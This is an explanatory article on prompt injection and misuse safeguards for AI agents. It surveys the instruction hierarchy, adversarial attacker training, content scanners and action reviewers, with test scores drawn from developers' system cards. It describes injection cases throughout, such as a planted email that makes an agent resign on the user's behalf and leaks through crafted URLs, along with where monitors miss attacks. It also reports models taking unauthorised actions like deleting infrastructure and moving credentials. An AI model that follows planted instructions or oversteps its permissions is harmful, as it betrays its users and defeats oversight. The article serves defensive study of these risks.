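# Safeguards against prompt injection and misuse in AI agent products

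## What AI agents can do and how they come to cause harm

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, to take actions for a user. For example, while a chatbot can describe how to book a flight, an agent can find the flight, fill in the passenger's details and pay. OpenAI released an agent that operates a web browser in January 2025, and by September 2026 it offered agents that keep working after the user closes the chat.

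An agent that can send email and spend money can cause harm by sending the wrong message or wasting the money. Sometimes an outsider causes this by planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and sometimes the user asks for something harmful. Developers have published some of their work against both problems, mostly in system cards, which are documents describing a model's or product's safety tests and safeguards.

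### From language model to agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer lets some of that text trigger actions. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a user asking an application about the weather in Paris. The application sends the model the question and a description of a tool called get_weather, which takes a location. The model returns a tool call, a short structured message that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location. The application, which is ordinary software, runs the tool and gets back a temperature of 25 degrees. It then sends the model the tool description, the question, the tool call and the result, and the model writes the answer that the user sees.

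The cycle can repeat as often as a task requires, and it works the same way when the tool issues a refund or sends an email. In an agent, unlike a fixed script, the model decides the order of the steps. *Trustworthy agents*, from Claude developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use". The application must still execute a call before anything happens in the outside world, so it is a natural place for checks.

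An agent's tools can return web pages or emails written by strangers, and this text enters the model's input in the same way as the user's question. The model receives it all as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is so hard to stop instructions hidden in such text from influencing the model. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into, say, a web form, and the database runs it. Engineers can stop this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no such barrier. If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it, the model processes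 both the request and the hidden instruction as text to continue. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to treat it that way, but the underlying technology does not itself separate data from instructions.

David C called language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. On this view, developers can make attacks less likely and less harmful but may never rule them out. OpenAI has a commercial interest in a more optimistic answer, but in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company compared the problem to scams on the web and thought it unlikely ever to be fully solved.

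### Who wants the harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, released with its browser agent in January 2025, sorts the dangers by which party is "misaligned": the user, who asks for a harmful task; the model, which makes a harmful error; or the website, which is hostile. The user or an outsider may intend the harm, or it may be accidental.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent reads, in order to redirect it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to research apartments. Text planted in one listing leads the agent to recommend that apartment regardless of the user's criteria. OpenAI staged a more drastic case in a test of its Atlas browser. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office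 reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

A surface is a setting where an agent meets outside content, such as a browser, a code repository or a connected mailbox. The same model can resist attacks better on one surface than on another. The security vendor NeuralTrust, summarising OpenAI's tests of its mid-2026 flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, reported robustness scores of 1.000 for attacks arriving through connectors (links to outside apps) and 0.910 for those arriving through function calls. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) similarly reports that attacks through tools and external content worked more often than attacks in the chat, which rarely worked.

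People use the term "prompt injection" in different ways. Some guidance, such as the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection*, uses "direct" injection for cases where the attacker types into the chat and "indirect" injection for cases where the instructions are in a document or web page. OpenAI has also used the term for tests in which the hostile text comes from the user. The narrower meaning, in which the attacker is always a third party, is useful because it distinguishes the attacker from the victim.

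Misuse is harm that the user intends and asks the agent to help with. OpenAI's rules for Operator forbade using it for fraud, for impersonating people without their consent and for obtaining illicit goods, among other things. OpenAI launched a later product, ChatGPT agent, with extra safeguards on the precautionary assumption that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. If an agent refuses a request, the user may try a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to help with something it was trained to refuse.

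An agent can make mistakes that cause harm nobody wants, even without an attacker. Before adding safeguards to Operator, OpenAI ran it on 100 prompts resembling everyday tasks such as purchases and email management, and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrongly dated reminder to take medication, and a food order with the wrong item. A hundred prompts give only a rough estimate of the error rate.

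The Operator card also classifies prompt injection as a model mistake, which is a fair description of the mechanism, since the model errs when it follows text an attacker has planted. But attackers will deliberately look for this error and repeat it wherever it works, so the error rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed.

Other cases are harder to classify. A user might paste a report into the chat without knowing that someone has hidden instructions in it. Although the user delivered the attack, this is prompt injection because the user does not want the result. The case is awkward for OpenAI's approach of training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones, because the untrusted ones arrive inside the user's own message.

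Planted text can lead an agent to request dangerous material. A safeguard that checks only the request cannot distinguish this from misuse by the account's owner. Refusing the request is right in both cases, but suspending the account would be wrong if planted text caused the request, because the owner is the victim. An attacker may also begin as a misusing user, by testing an injection on their own account, and become a third party when they use it against someone else. OpenAI expects its monitors to catch some of this testing before the attack reaches others.

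Agents can also cause harm by mistake when instructions are vague. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent asked to prepare a company's board presentation. The agent might search a connected Google Drive and pull figures from several spreadsheets, choosing for itself which files to open. If it put confidential salaries on a slide, that would be a mistake that nobody intended. Mistakes can be serious: according to NeuralTrust, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took actions users had not authorised more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, and attributed this to the model's greater persistence. Broad instructions also help attackers. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review one's emails and "take whatever action is needed", because such latitude makes it easier for hidden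 text to mislead the model.

### How the tools and the stakes grew

OpenAI's Operator agent worked in a browser, using screenshots to see the page and a cursor and keyboard to act on it. When OpenAI offered the underlying model to outside developers in March 2025, it added a warning to the system card that developers could now connect the model to a computer's operating system, where a successful prompt injection could do more damage.

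An attacker can gain little from an agent with few tools, such as deep research, which searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) describes only two kinds of harm from prompt injection. The agent might give a wrong answer, such as recommending the wrong product, or it might leak private data from the conversation. OpenAI reduced the risk of leaks by preventing the agent from constructing web addresses or visiting arbitrary ones, because an address can carry data. If an agent adds a password to the end of a link and opens it, the site's owner receives the password. The agent could also run code, but only in an isolated environment with no internet connection.

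Five months later OpenAI combined the two products. ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, had deep research's ability to investigate a question, Operator's browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to accounts such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) adds a third harm to the earlier two, actions that the user did not intend, and acknowledges that an injection could have a greater impact because the agent has more tools at once. The combination of tools matters more than their number, because a web page can supply the attacker's instructions, a connected account can supply the private data, and a form on another site can carry the data out, even if each tool is working as designed. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model on its own gave way to a third of the attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak sensitive data. OpenAI restricted the terminal's network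 access at launch and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not extract what was in it.

Browser agents then moved closer to the user's own accounts. Atlas, a complete browser with a built-in agent, was released in October 2025. After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic moved its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, from research preview to beta for all Max subscribers. Anthropic said that browsing increases the risk of prompt injection because any page, advertisement or script could carry instructions, and because the agent can respond in many ways, from filling in forms to downloading files.

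In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its products around ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a project across a user's apps and files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) also announced that Codex, its coding agent with more than five million weekly users, would merge into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI set 9 August as the closing date for its Atlas browser and moved agentic browsing into the same app, Stan reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work agent with GPT-5.6 models* places ChatGPT Work alongside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for working with local files and controlling the user's computer.

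The newest agents are OpenAI's "dots", which are always-on personal agents. Each dot runs on its own cloud computer with a browser, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). It asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's current agents are ChatGPT Work, Codex and dots, but some of the most detailed testing it has published covers Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas.

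### The defences and how developers score them

No single safeguard addresses all of these risks, so developers layer several. The table sorts these safeguards into six groups, with examples from OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent.

| Defence | What it does | Main target | Example in ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to ignore instructions planted in what it reads | Prompt injection | Practice in resisting injected instructions |
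| Monitors | Check inputs, actions or outputs with a separate model or classifier, and can block them | Prompt injection, misuse | Filters that OpenAI can update quickly after a new attack |
| Confirmations | Pause the agent until the user approves an action | Mistakes, prompt injection | A pause before a purchase or an email |
| Limits on access | Restrict what the agent can reach, whatever the model does | Prompt injection | Memory off, terminal mostly cut off from the internet |
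| Refusals | Have the model decline harmful tasks | Misuse | No gambling, no bank transfers |
| Account enforcement | Lets the developer act against users who break its rules | Misuse | Automated and human review of suspected abuse |

Most of these safeguards help against some harms and not others. A confirmation doesn't prevent misuse, because a user who wants the harm will approve it. Account enforcement doesn't work against an outsider who never had an account. OpenAI's card lists one safeguard, Watch Mode, against all three sources of harm. It pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, when the user stops watching. That makes sense for mistakes and injections, but it presumably only slows a malicious user down. It also seems unsuited to a dot, whose purpose is to keep working unattended.

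Unlike the other safeguards, limits on access can hold even after an attack has deceived the model. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and deals with people who may be lying, so the employer limits what the worker can give away. David C likewise urged developers to prioritize safeguards that do not depend on a language model over attempts to keep malicious text out.

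Tests of a monitor usually report recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful. On a test set with 77 injection attempts, Operator's monitor missed one, for a recall of 99 percent, and had a precision of 90 percent. OpenAI also ran it on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, and it wrongly flagged 46, or about one in 300. Precision depends on how common attacks are. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, a monitor with these error rates would raise about 34 false alarms for every attack it caught.

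The usual measure for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. In one of the deep research tests, planted text tried to make the agent output a set phrase as its final answer. It succeeded in 4.04 percent of 198 cases before OpenAI's mitigations and in none of 197 afterwards. OpenAI expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set. An attacker who can revise a failed attempt and try again is also more likely to succeed than one limited to a fixed list of examples, so a success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also given.

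## Training models to ignore instructions in what they read

A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of text, so it has to learn whose instructions to follow. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources of text by their authority. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists four levels, from highest to lowest: system messages, messages from the developer who built the application, messages from the user, and tool responses, which include any web page, email or file the agent opens. Each piece of text carries a label with its level, and when two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level.

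Suppose an airline builds a booking assistant and tells it never to refund more than £200 without staff approval. If a passenger tells the assistant to ignore the limit, the model should keep to it, because the developer's instructions take priority over the user's. Later the assistant looks up hotels, and one hotel's page contains an instruction to send the passenger's passport number to an outside address. The model should ignore this too, even though neither the airline nor the passenger has forbidden it. The model should follow a user's instructions unless a higher authority, such as the developer, overrides them, but instructions on a web page have no authority, and the model should treat them only as part of the page's content.

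Conflicts between the upper levels are fairly easy to turn into training tasks. Wallace and colleagues used one kind of task in which a higher-ranking message tells the model never to reveal a PIN, an attacker writes a lower-ranking message, and a program checks whether the model reveals the PIN.

Planted text is harder to train against than jailbreaks, because refusing is not enough. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model facing a jailbreak only needs to refuse, whereas the hotel page with the planted instruction also has the room prices the passenger asked for. If the agent stops work, the attack fails, but so does the passenger's task. The paper therefore measures the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent still completes the user's task, and the share of tasks it completes when there is no attack. The first measure alone would give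 a perfect score to a useless agent that refused to open any web page.

### When the user says "do what this email asks"

The hierarchy is less clear when a user tells an agent to follow the instructions in a document. Suppose a landlord emails a tenant to request a signed form, and the tenant tells an agent to "do what this email asks". The agent should send the form, because ignoring the request on the grounds that it came from a third party would mean disobeying the user.

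Now suppose the email also includes a request for three months of bank statements and, in hidden text at the bottom, a request for the contents of the tenant's inbox. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes third-party attacks as malicious instructions that try to redirect an agent "beyond the user's request". Sending the inbox clearly goes beyond it, since the tenant meant the requests they had seen or would expect from a landlord. The bank statements are harder to judge. Some landlords ask for them, but the model may not have enough information to determine whether the tenant read that far or whether the landlord really wrote the email. The hierarchy ranks the user above the email, but it doesn't determine how much the user meant to delegate.

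Users cannot hand over authority that they lack, so if the developer requires approval before documents leave the account, nothing in the email can waive that requirement. Within those limits, it is sensible for the agent to send the form and ask about the bank statements. The difficulty also helps explain why OpenAI advises against very broad instructions, since an attack can do a lot without going beyond them.

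OpenAI's training mostly covers clearer cases, where the attacker has goals such as leaking private data, running untrusted code or deleting directories. Hardly any user would want these things done, so a high score on such tests is weak evidence that a model would handle the landlord's email correctly.

### ChatGPT agent's scores in July 2025

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it published results from four tests of how well training had taught the model to resist planted text. The table shows the share of cases in which the model resisted, along with the results for two versions of the older Operator agent, built on GPT-4o and o3.

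| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator o3 | Operator 4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions and leak attempts in web text, synthetic examples | 99.5% | not given | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, scenarios from red teaming | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Attempts to leak data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Attempts to make the agent fetch data and leak it, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

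The model scored highest on synthetic examples, lower in the visual browser, where OpenAI drew on scenarios that red teamers had identified, and lowest on attacks aimed at private data. OpenAI noted that the figures cover only the model's behaviour, so they do not show how often data would have leaked in use. But the model still left many attacks for the safeguards around it to stop.

The new agent did worse than Operator o3 in both leak tests. The two-point gap may well be chance. The eight-point gap is harder to judge because OpenAI did not give the number of cases. It could easily be chance if each model faced 100 cases, but almost certainly not if each faced 1,000. Either way, the new agent showed no clear advantage against the attacks that mattered most.

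### Turning successful attacks into training data

One way to improve such scores is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model, train it on the attacks that worked, and then attack the new version. People can write only so many attacks. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model trained on a limited collection soon learns the particular patterns in it and stays vulnerable to an attacker who changes approach. OpenAI therefore trains other models to attack it.

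OpenAI described this loop in December 2025, after updating the agent in its Atlas browser. It had trained a language model as an attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and can repeat the process several times before submitting a final version.

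When the attacker finds a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI trains an updated agent on them, prioritizing those the current agent fails to resist. The December update followed one such discovery, and OpenAI had already sent the retrained model to all Atlas users when it published the account. Some attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

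The same discoveries can reveal weaknesses in the monitors or in the safety instructions that accompany each task. OpenAI can also feed techniques from real attacks into the loop. It expects to stay ahead of outsiders partly because its attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. This is an advantage, but it depends on the internal attacker trying the right kinds of attacks. OpenAI's post did not give success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to tell how much protection the retraining added.

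### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI published its work on GPT-Red, a much larger effort of the same kind. The company started from GPT-5.5, then its best model, and used roughly as much computing power on GPT-Red, the attacker, as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which the attacker and the models defending against it learn at the same time.

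Each round begins with an ordinary agent task, such as searching the web or editing code. The training software chooses a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak data. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits one. GPT-Red gets no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach. Otherwise, the defender resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender gets one if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Both then learn from the result.

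Rewarding the defender for finishing the task discourages it from becoming safe by giving up. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post announcing the work, OpenAI acknowledges that a model that does less is naturally harder to attack. OpenAI tested for this and found that the training did not affect general capabilities and that the gains in robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts on the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red internal because the model is a capable attack tool.

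### Why a stronger attacker may not produce a stronger defender

An attacker can succeed often by using the same trick over and over, and a defender trained on its successes learns mainly to resist that trick. He and colleagues studied this in two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both learn by a method called group relative policy optimization. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, and each scores 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The method then converts each score *r* into an advantage,

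*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the average score in the group and *σ* is the standard deviation. If two attacks out of eight work, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the attacks with positive values more likely. The formula gives the same credit to a new strategy as to a reworded old one. Once the attacker has found something that works, repeating it is an easy way to keep scoring.

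Both attackers include measures to encourage variety, but these measure only wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing the same attack. While each attacker was being trained against the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith's attacks succeeded 68.75 percent of the time and RL-Hammer's 33.39 percent. He and colleagues then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen. The strongest of these succeeded 47.5 percent of the time against the copy trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5 percent against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith had been the more successful attacker.

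PIPETTE, a system from He and colleagues, breaks successful attacks down into recurring components and gives the attacker extra reward for a success that the known components cannot explain. It also gives the defender feedback on individual tokens of its output. A single score for a whole run cannot show which step went wrong, so a defender trained that way may learn to abandon any task where something looks suspicious. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, adaptive attacks succeeded 0 to 10 percent of the time against the three models tested, and the agents stayed nearly as useful as before. These were small models, and the method may not carry over to the much larger ones in commercial agents.

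OpenAI had the same problem in early trials with one defender, where its attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to adjust to its target.

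### What a score against one's own attacker means

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship trained with GPT-Red's help, failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections. These attacks come in the user's own message, so the figure covers the upper levels of the instruction hierarchy, not text planted in what the model reads.

Results for planted text varied with the test. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with several collections of tasks and all agentic coding tasks. On these held-back tests, the model's success rate rose above 50 percent during training and peaked at 89 percent. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red wrote new attacks for scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, and fewer than 4 percent succeeded. The attacks people had written for that competition all failed.

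All of these figures describe the same model. The lowest come from tests that OpenAI deliberately made difficult, so they do not predict how often real attacks would work. But the figures show that a model can resist nearly all attacks in one set and a much smaller share of those in another.

OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On its internal tests of planted text, the defender's average success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. The 96.23 percent figure is presumably for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the card mostly compares Astra with. Astra scored 99.99 percent on the instruction hierarchy tests. OpenAI also retired two older sets of injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

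These scores are good evidence that Astra resists the kinds of attack that GPT-Red produces, and GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In the competition's scenarios, it found a working attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent for human red teamers. But if OpenAI uses the same attacker to train and test a model, a strategy that the attacker never tries will be missing from both, and the model could score 99.79 percent while still being vulnerable to it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red has missed, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

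On attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated success rate against Astra was 8.5 percent over 15 attempts per scenario. A failure rate of 0.21 percent per attempt would add up to at most about 3 percent over 15 attempts, so the extra attempts explain only part of the gap between the two rates. Gray Swan's attacks and scenarios must have been harder for the model than OpenAI's own.

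In another test, OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, where some messages urged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52 percent of the time, despite its training against GPT-Red. OpenAI had designed the test to provoke this behaviour and revised it repeatedly, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably be far lower. Even so, the resistance to planted instructions that the model had learned in one setting did not reliably carry over to another. Astra read the board in some runs but never followed the instructions.

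### Robustness can fall between versions

A new model is not always as robust as the last one. ChatGPT agent's results compared with Operator o3's may be an example. Models of the same generation can also differ widely. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol matched Astra's 99.99 percent on direct attacks but scored 97.13 percent on planted text. If OpenAI used the same test for both, Sol failed on planted text nearly 14 times as often as Astra.

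More recently, OpenAI said it adjusted how readily its two November models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). This shows that resistance to attack can decline even at a company that trains for it heavily. It is not evidence of a decline against prompt injection, because a model can become easier to jailbreak without becoming easier to hijack through a web page.

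Developers can catch some of these declines by replaying old attacks against each new model. OpenAI did this with earlier jailbreaks before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Replaying attacks also makes sense for a business that builds an agent on someone else's model, since an upgraded model may not resist attacks as well as the old one did. Old attacks cannot reveal a weakness to new ones, so developers also have to search for new attacks.

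## Checking what an agent reads and does

Training does not stop every attack, so developers also use monitors. A content scanner looks for planted instructions in the web pages, emails and files that reach the agent. An action reviewer checks what the agent is about to do, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and can block it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the returns policies of three shoe shops and email a summary to a colleague. One shop's page contains planted instructions to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address. If a scanner checks the page first and detects the attack, it can withhold the page or add a warning, and the agent will probably never try to forward anything. But a scanner that checks the page without the user's request may miss an instruction that looks like a routine notice, or flag a harmless line asking customers to log in.

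If the scanner misses the attack and the agent follows the planted instructions, the agent will propose forwarding the invoices. The reviewer can compare that action with the user's request, which did not mention invoices, and block it without knowing what caused it. The reviewer can therefore also catch ordinary mistakes, such as emailing the summary to the wrong Sam, which a scanner cannot catch because there is no planted text to find.

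A subtler attack could easily get past the reviewer. For example, the planted text might lead the agent to misreport the shop's policy. The agent's only action would still be to email Sam a summary, as the user asked. Only the scanner has a real chance of catching this attack.

### How a content scanner works

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner from Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser. Developers mark every tool that can return outside content, such as one that opens web pages or reads email. Whenever the agent uses a marked tool, the scanner takes the raw content and discards any AI-written summary, which might leave out the attack. It splits long pages into chunks and classifies them in parallel while the agent plans its next step.

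If BrowseSafe flags any chunk, it replaces the whole result with a placeholder that tells the agent what happened but omits the details of the attack, since the agent might otherwise follow the injected instructions while explaining them to the user. Blocking a page because of one chunk reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless chunks would block about 10 percent of harmless ten-chunk pages, assuming independent errors (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

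On a test set of 3,680 pages, about half of which contained attacks, BrowseSafe caught 84.1 percent of the attacks, and 97.8 percent of the pages it flagged did contain one. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller open classifier, caught 22 percent at best. Anthropic's general-purpose Sonnet 4.5 caught about 80 percent when it reasoned first, but the Sonnet versions took 23 to 36 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than a second. BrowseSafe had an advantage because Perplexity had trained it on similar pages. Zhang and colleagues expected most of the other models to do as well or better with the same training.

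They also retrained the scanner without some kinds of examples. The standard version's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.905. The score did not fall on unfamiliar websites, but it fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 when attackers put their text in unfamiliar parts of the page.

Many scanners have the same weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 detectors and averaged their balanced accuracy, which counts attacks and harmless pages equally, so guessing scores 50 percent. Of the 11 attack types, those in languages other than English were the hardest to detect, at 76.0 percent, compared with 85.0 percent for attempts to extract the agent's system instructions. The researchers concluded that current detectors rely heavily on features of English. The detectors also did worse when attackers avoided obvious commands, and when the attack text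 was in a visible footer or table instead of hidden code. BrowseSafe checks only text, so it cannot catch an attack inside an image.

### When a page's instructions are useful

Agents should follow some of the instructions they find on web pages. For example, a checkout page may tell customers to log in first, and an agent that ignores this cannot finish the purchase. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such cases. It combines 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life with attacks to make 560 test cases. Every task requires the agent to adjust its plan as it goes and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. In the older AgentDojo test, only 6 of the 97 tasks require replanning and there are few helpful instructions, so a defence can score well by having the agent ignore every third-party instruction.

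Li and colleagues tested ten defences and concluded that almost all of them either gave too little security or blocked too much. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, had trouble telling helpful instructions from attacks, and agents using them completed almost no tasks. PromptGuard-2 let too many attacks through. Defences that hold the agent to a plan made in advance also made it much less useful.

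The main comparison used GPT-4o, an already old model, and a newer agent would resist more of the attacks on its own. But a filter that removes the instruction to log in would cause the same problem for any agent.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the scanner flags something. BrowseSafe withholds the entire page. PromptArmor, another defence that Li and colleagues describe, removes only the suspicious instructions, so the agent stays more useful. Anthropic's scanner leaves the content in place and adds a warning. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but the agent still sees any real attack and has to heed the warning.

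Improving detection and warnings can make attacks much less likely to succeed. When Anthropic tested its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against the model alone, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones.

Action reviewers can also block too much. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a reviewer that checks actions before the agent's tools run, uses AgentDyn to test whether agents can still finish legitimate tasks.

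### Anthropic's auto mode

Auto mode combines a content scanner with an action reviewer. Anthropic built it to replace most requests for user approval in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use it from 14 August, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps.

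Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes both parts. The scanner, which the company calls a probe, checks web pages, files and other tool results. If it finds a likely attack, it adds a warning for the agent to treat the content with suspicion and return to what the user asked for. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes its probes as lightweight detectors trained on a model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

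The reviewer, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, checks actions that could do real damage, such as shell commands and web requests. It does not check file reads, or file edits within the project folder. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the pages the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so neither planted text nor a deceived agent's justifications can influence it directly. But it also lacks some useful context. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent supplies a job number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

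The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic measured their errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
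| 52 real cases of the agent exceeding its instructions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure represents only about nine cases, so it is a rough estimate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might take a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

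When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops and asks the user.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. It also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement was not limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

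### The browser results

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports a test of auto mode in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of training. Professional red teamers supplied the attacks, and a program checked whether each attack succeeded. Each environment, or scenario, allowed ten attempts. The table shows the results for models using extended thinking.

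| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

The percentages are shares of attempts. Attackers succeeded in 3.70 percent of attempts against Opus 5, but they succeeded at least once in 8.5 percent of scenarios. Sonnet 5 looks four times as robust as Opus 5 by attempts, but the two are nearly equal by scenarios. Opus 5's failures, about 48, came from 11 scenarios, where attacks worked more than four times in ten on average. Sonnet 5 had about 12 failures across nine scenarios.

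The figures without safeguards measure the models alone. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always uses at least the probes for customers.

Zero successful attacks is a strong result, especially for Mythos 5, which was vulnerable in more than half of the scenarios without safeguards. A true failure rate of about 2 percent of scenarios could still produce zero successes by chance. The attacks may also have been easier to stop than ones designed to defeat auto mode. Anthropic introduced a set of 129 environments with Opus 4.8 and said red teamers had developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7. The Opus 5 test appears to use the same set.

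Opus 4.8's own system card confirms the 31.5 percent figure and reports that safeguards reduced it to 0.5 percent. Measured by scenario, the rate fell from 62.8 to 3.9 percent. Anthropic calls these "deployed safeguards" and does not mention auto mode, so the 0.08 percent in the later card probably reflects a different set of protections. The earlier safeguards helped some models much less. They reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 50.7 to 23.6 percent of attempts.

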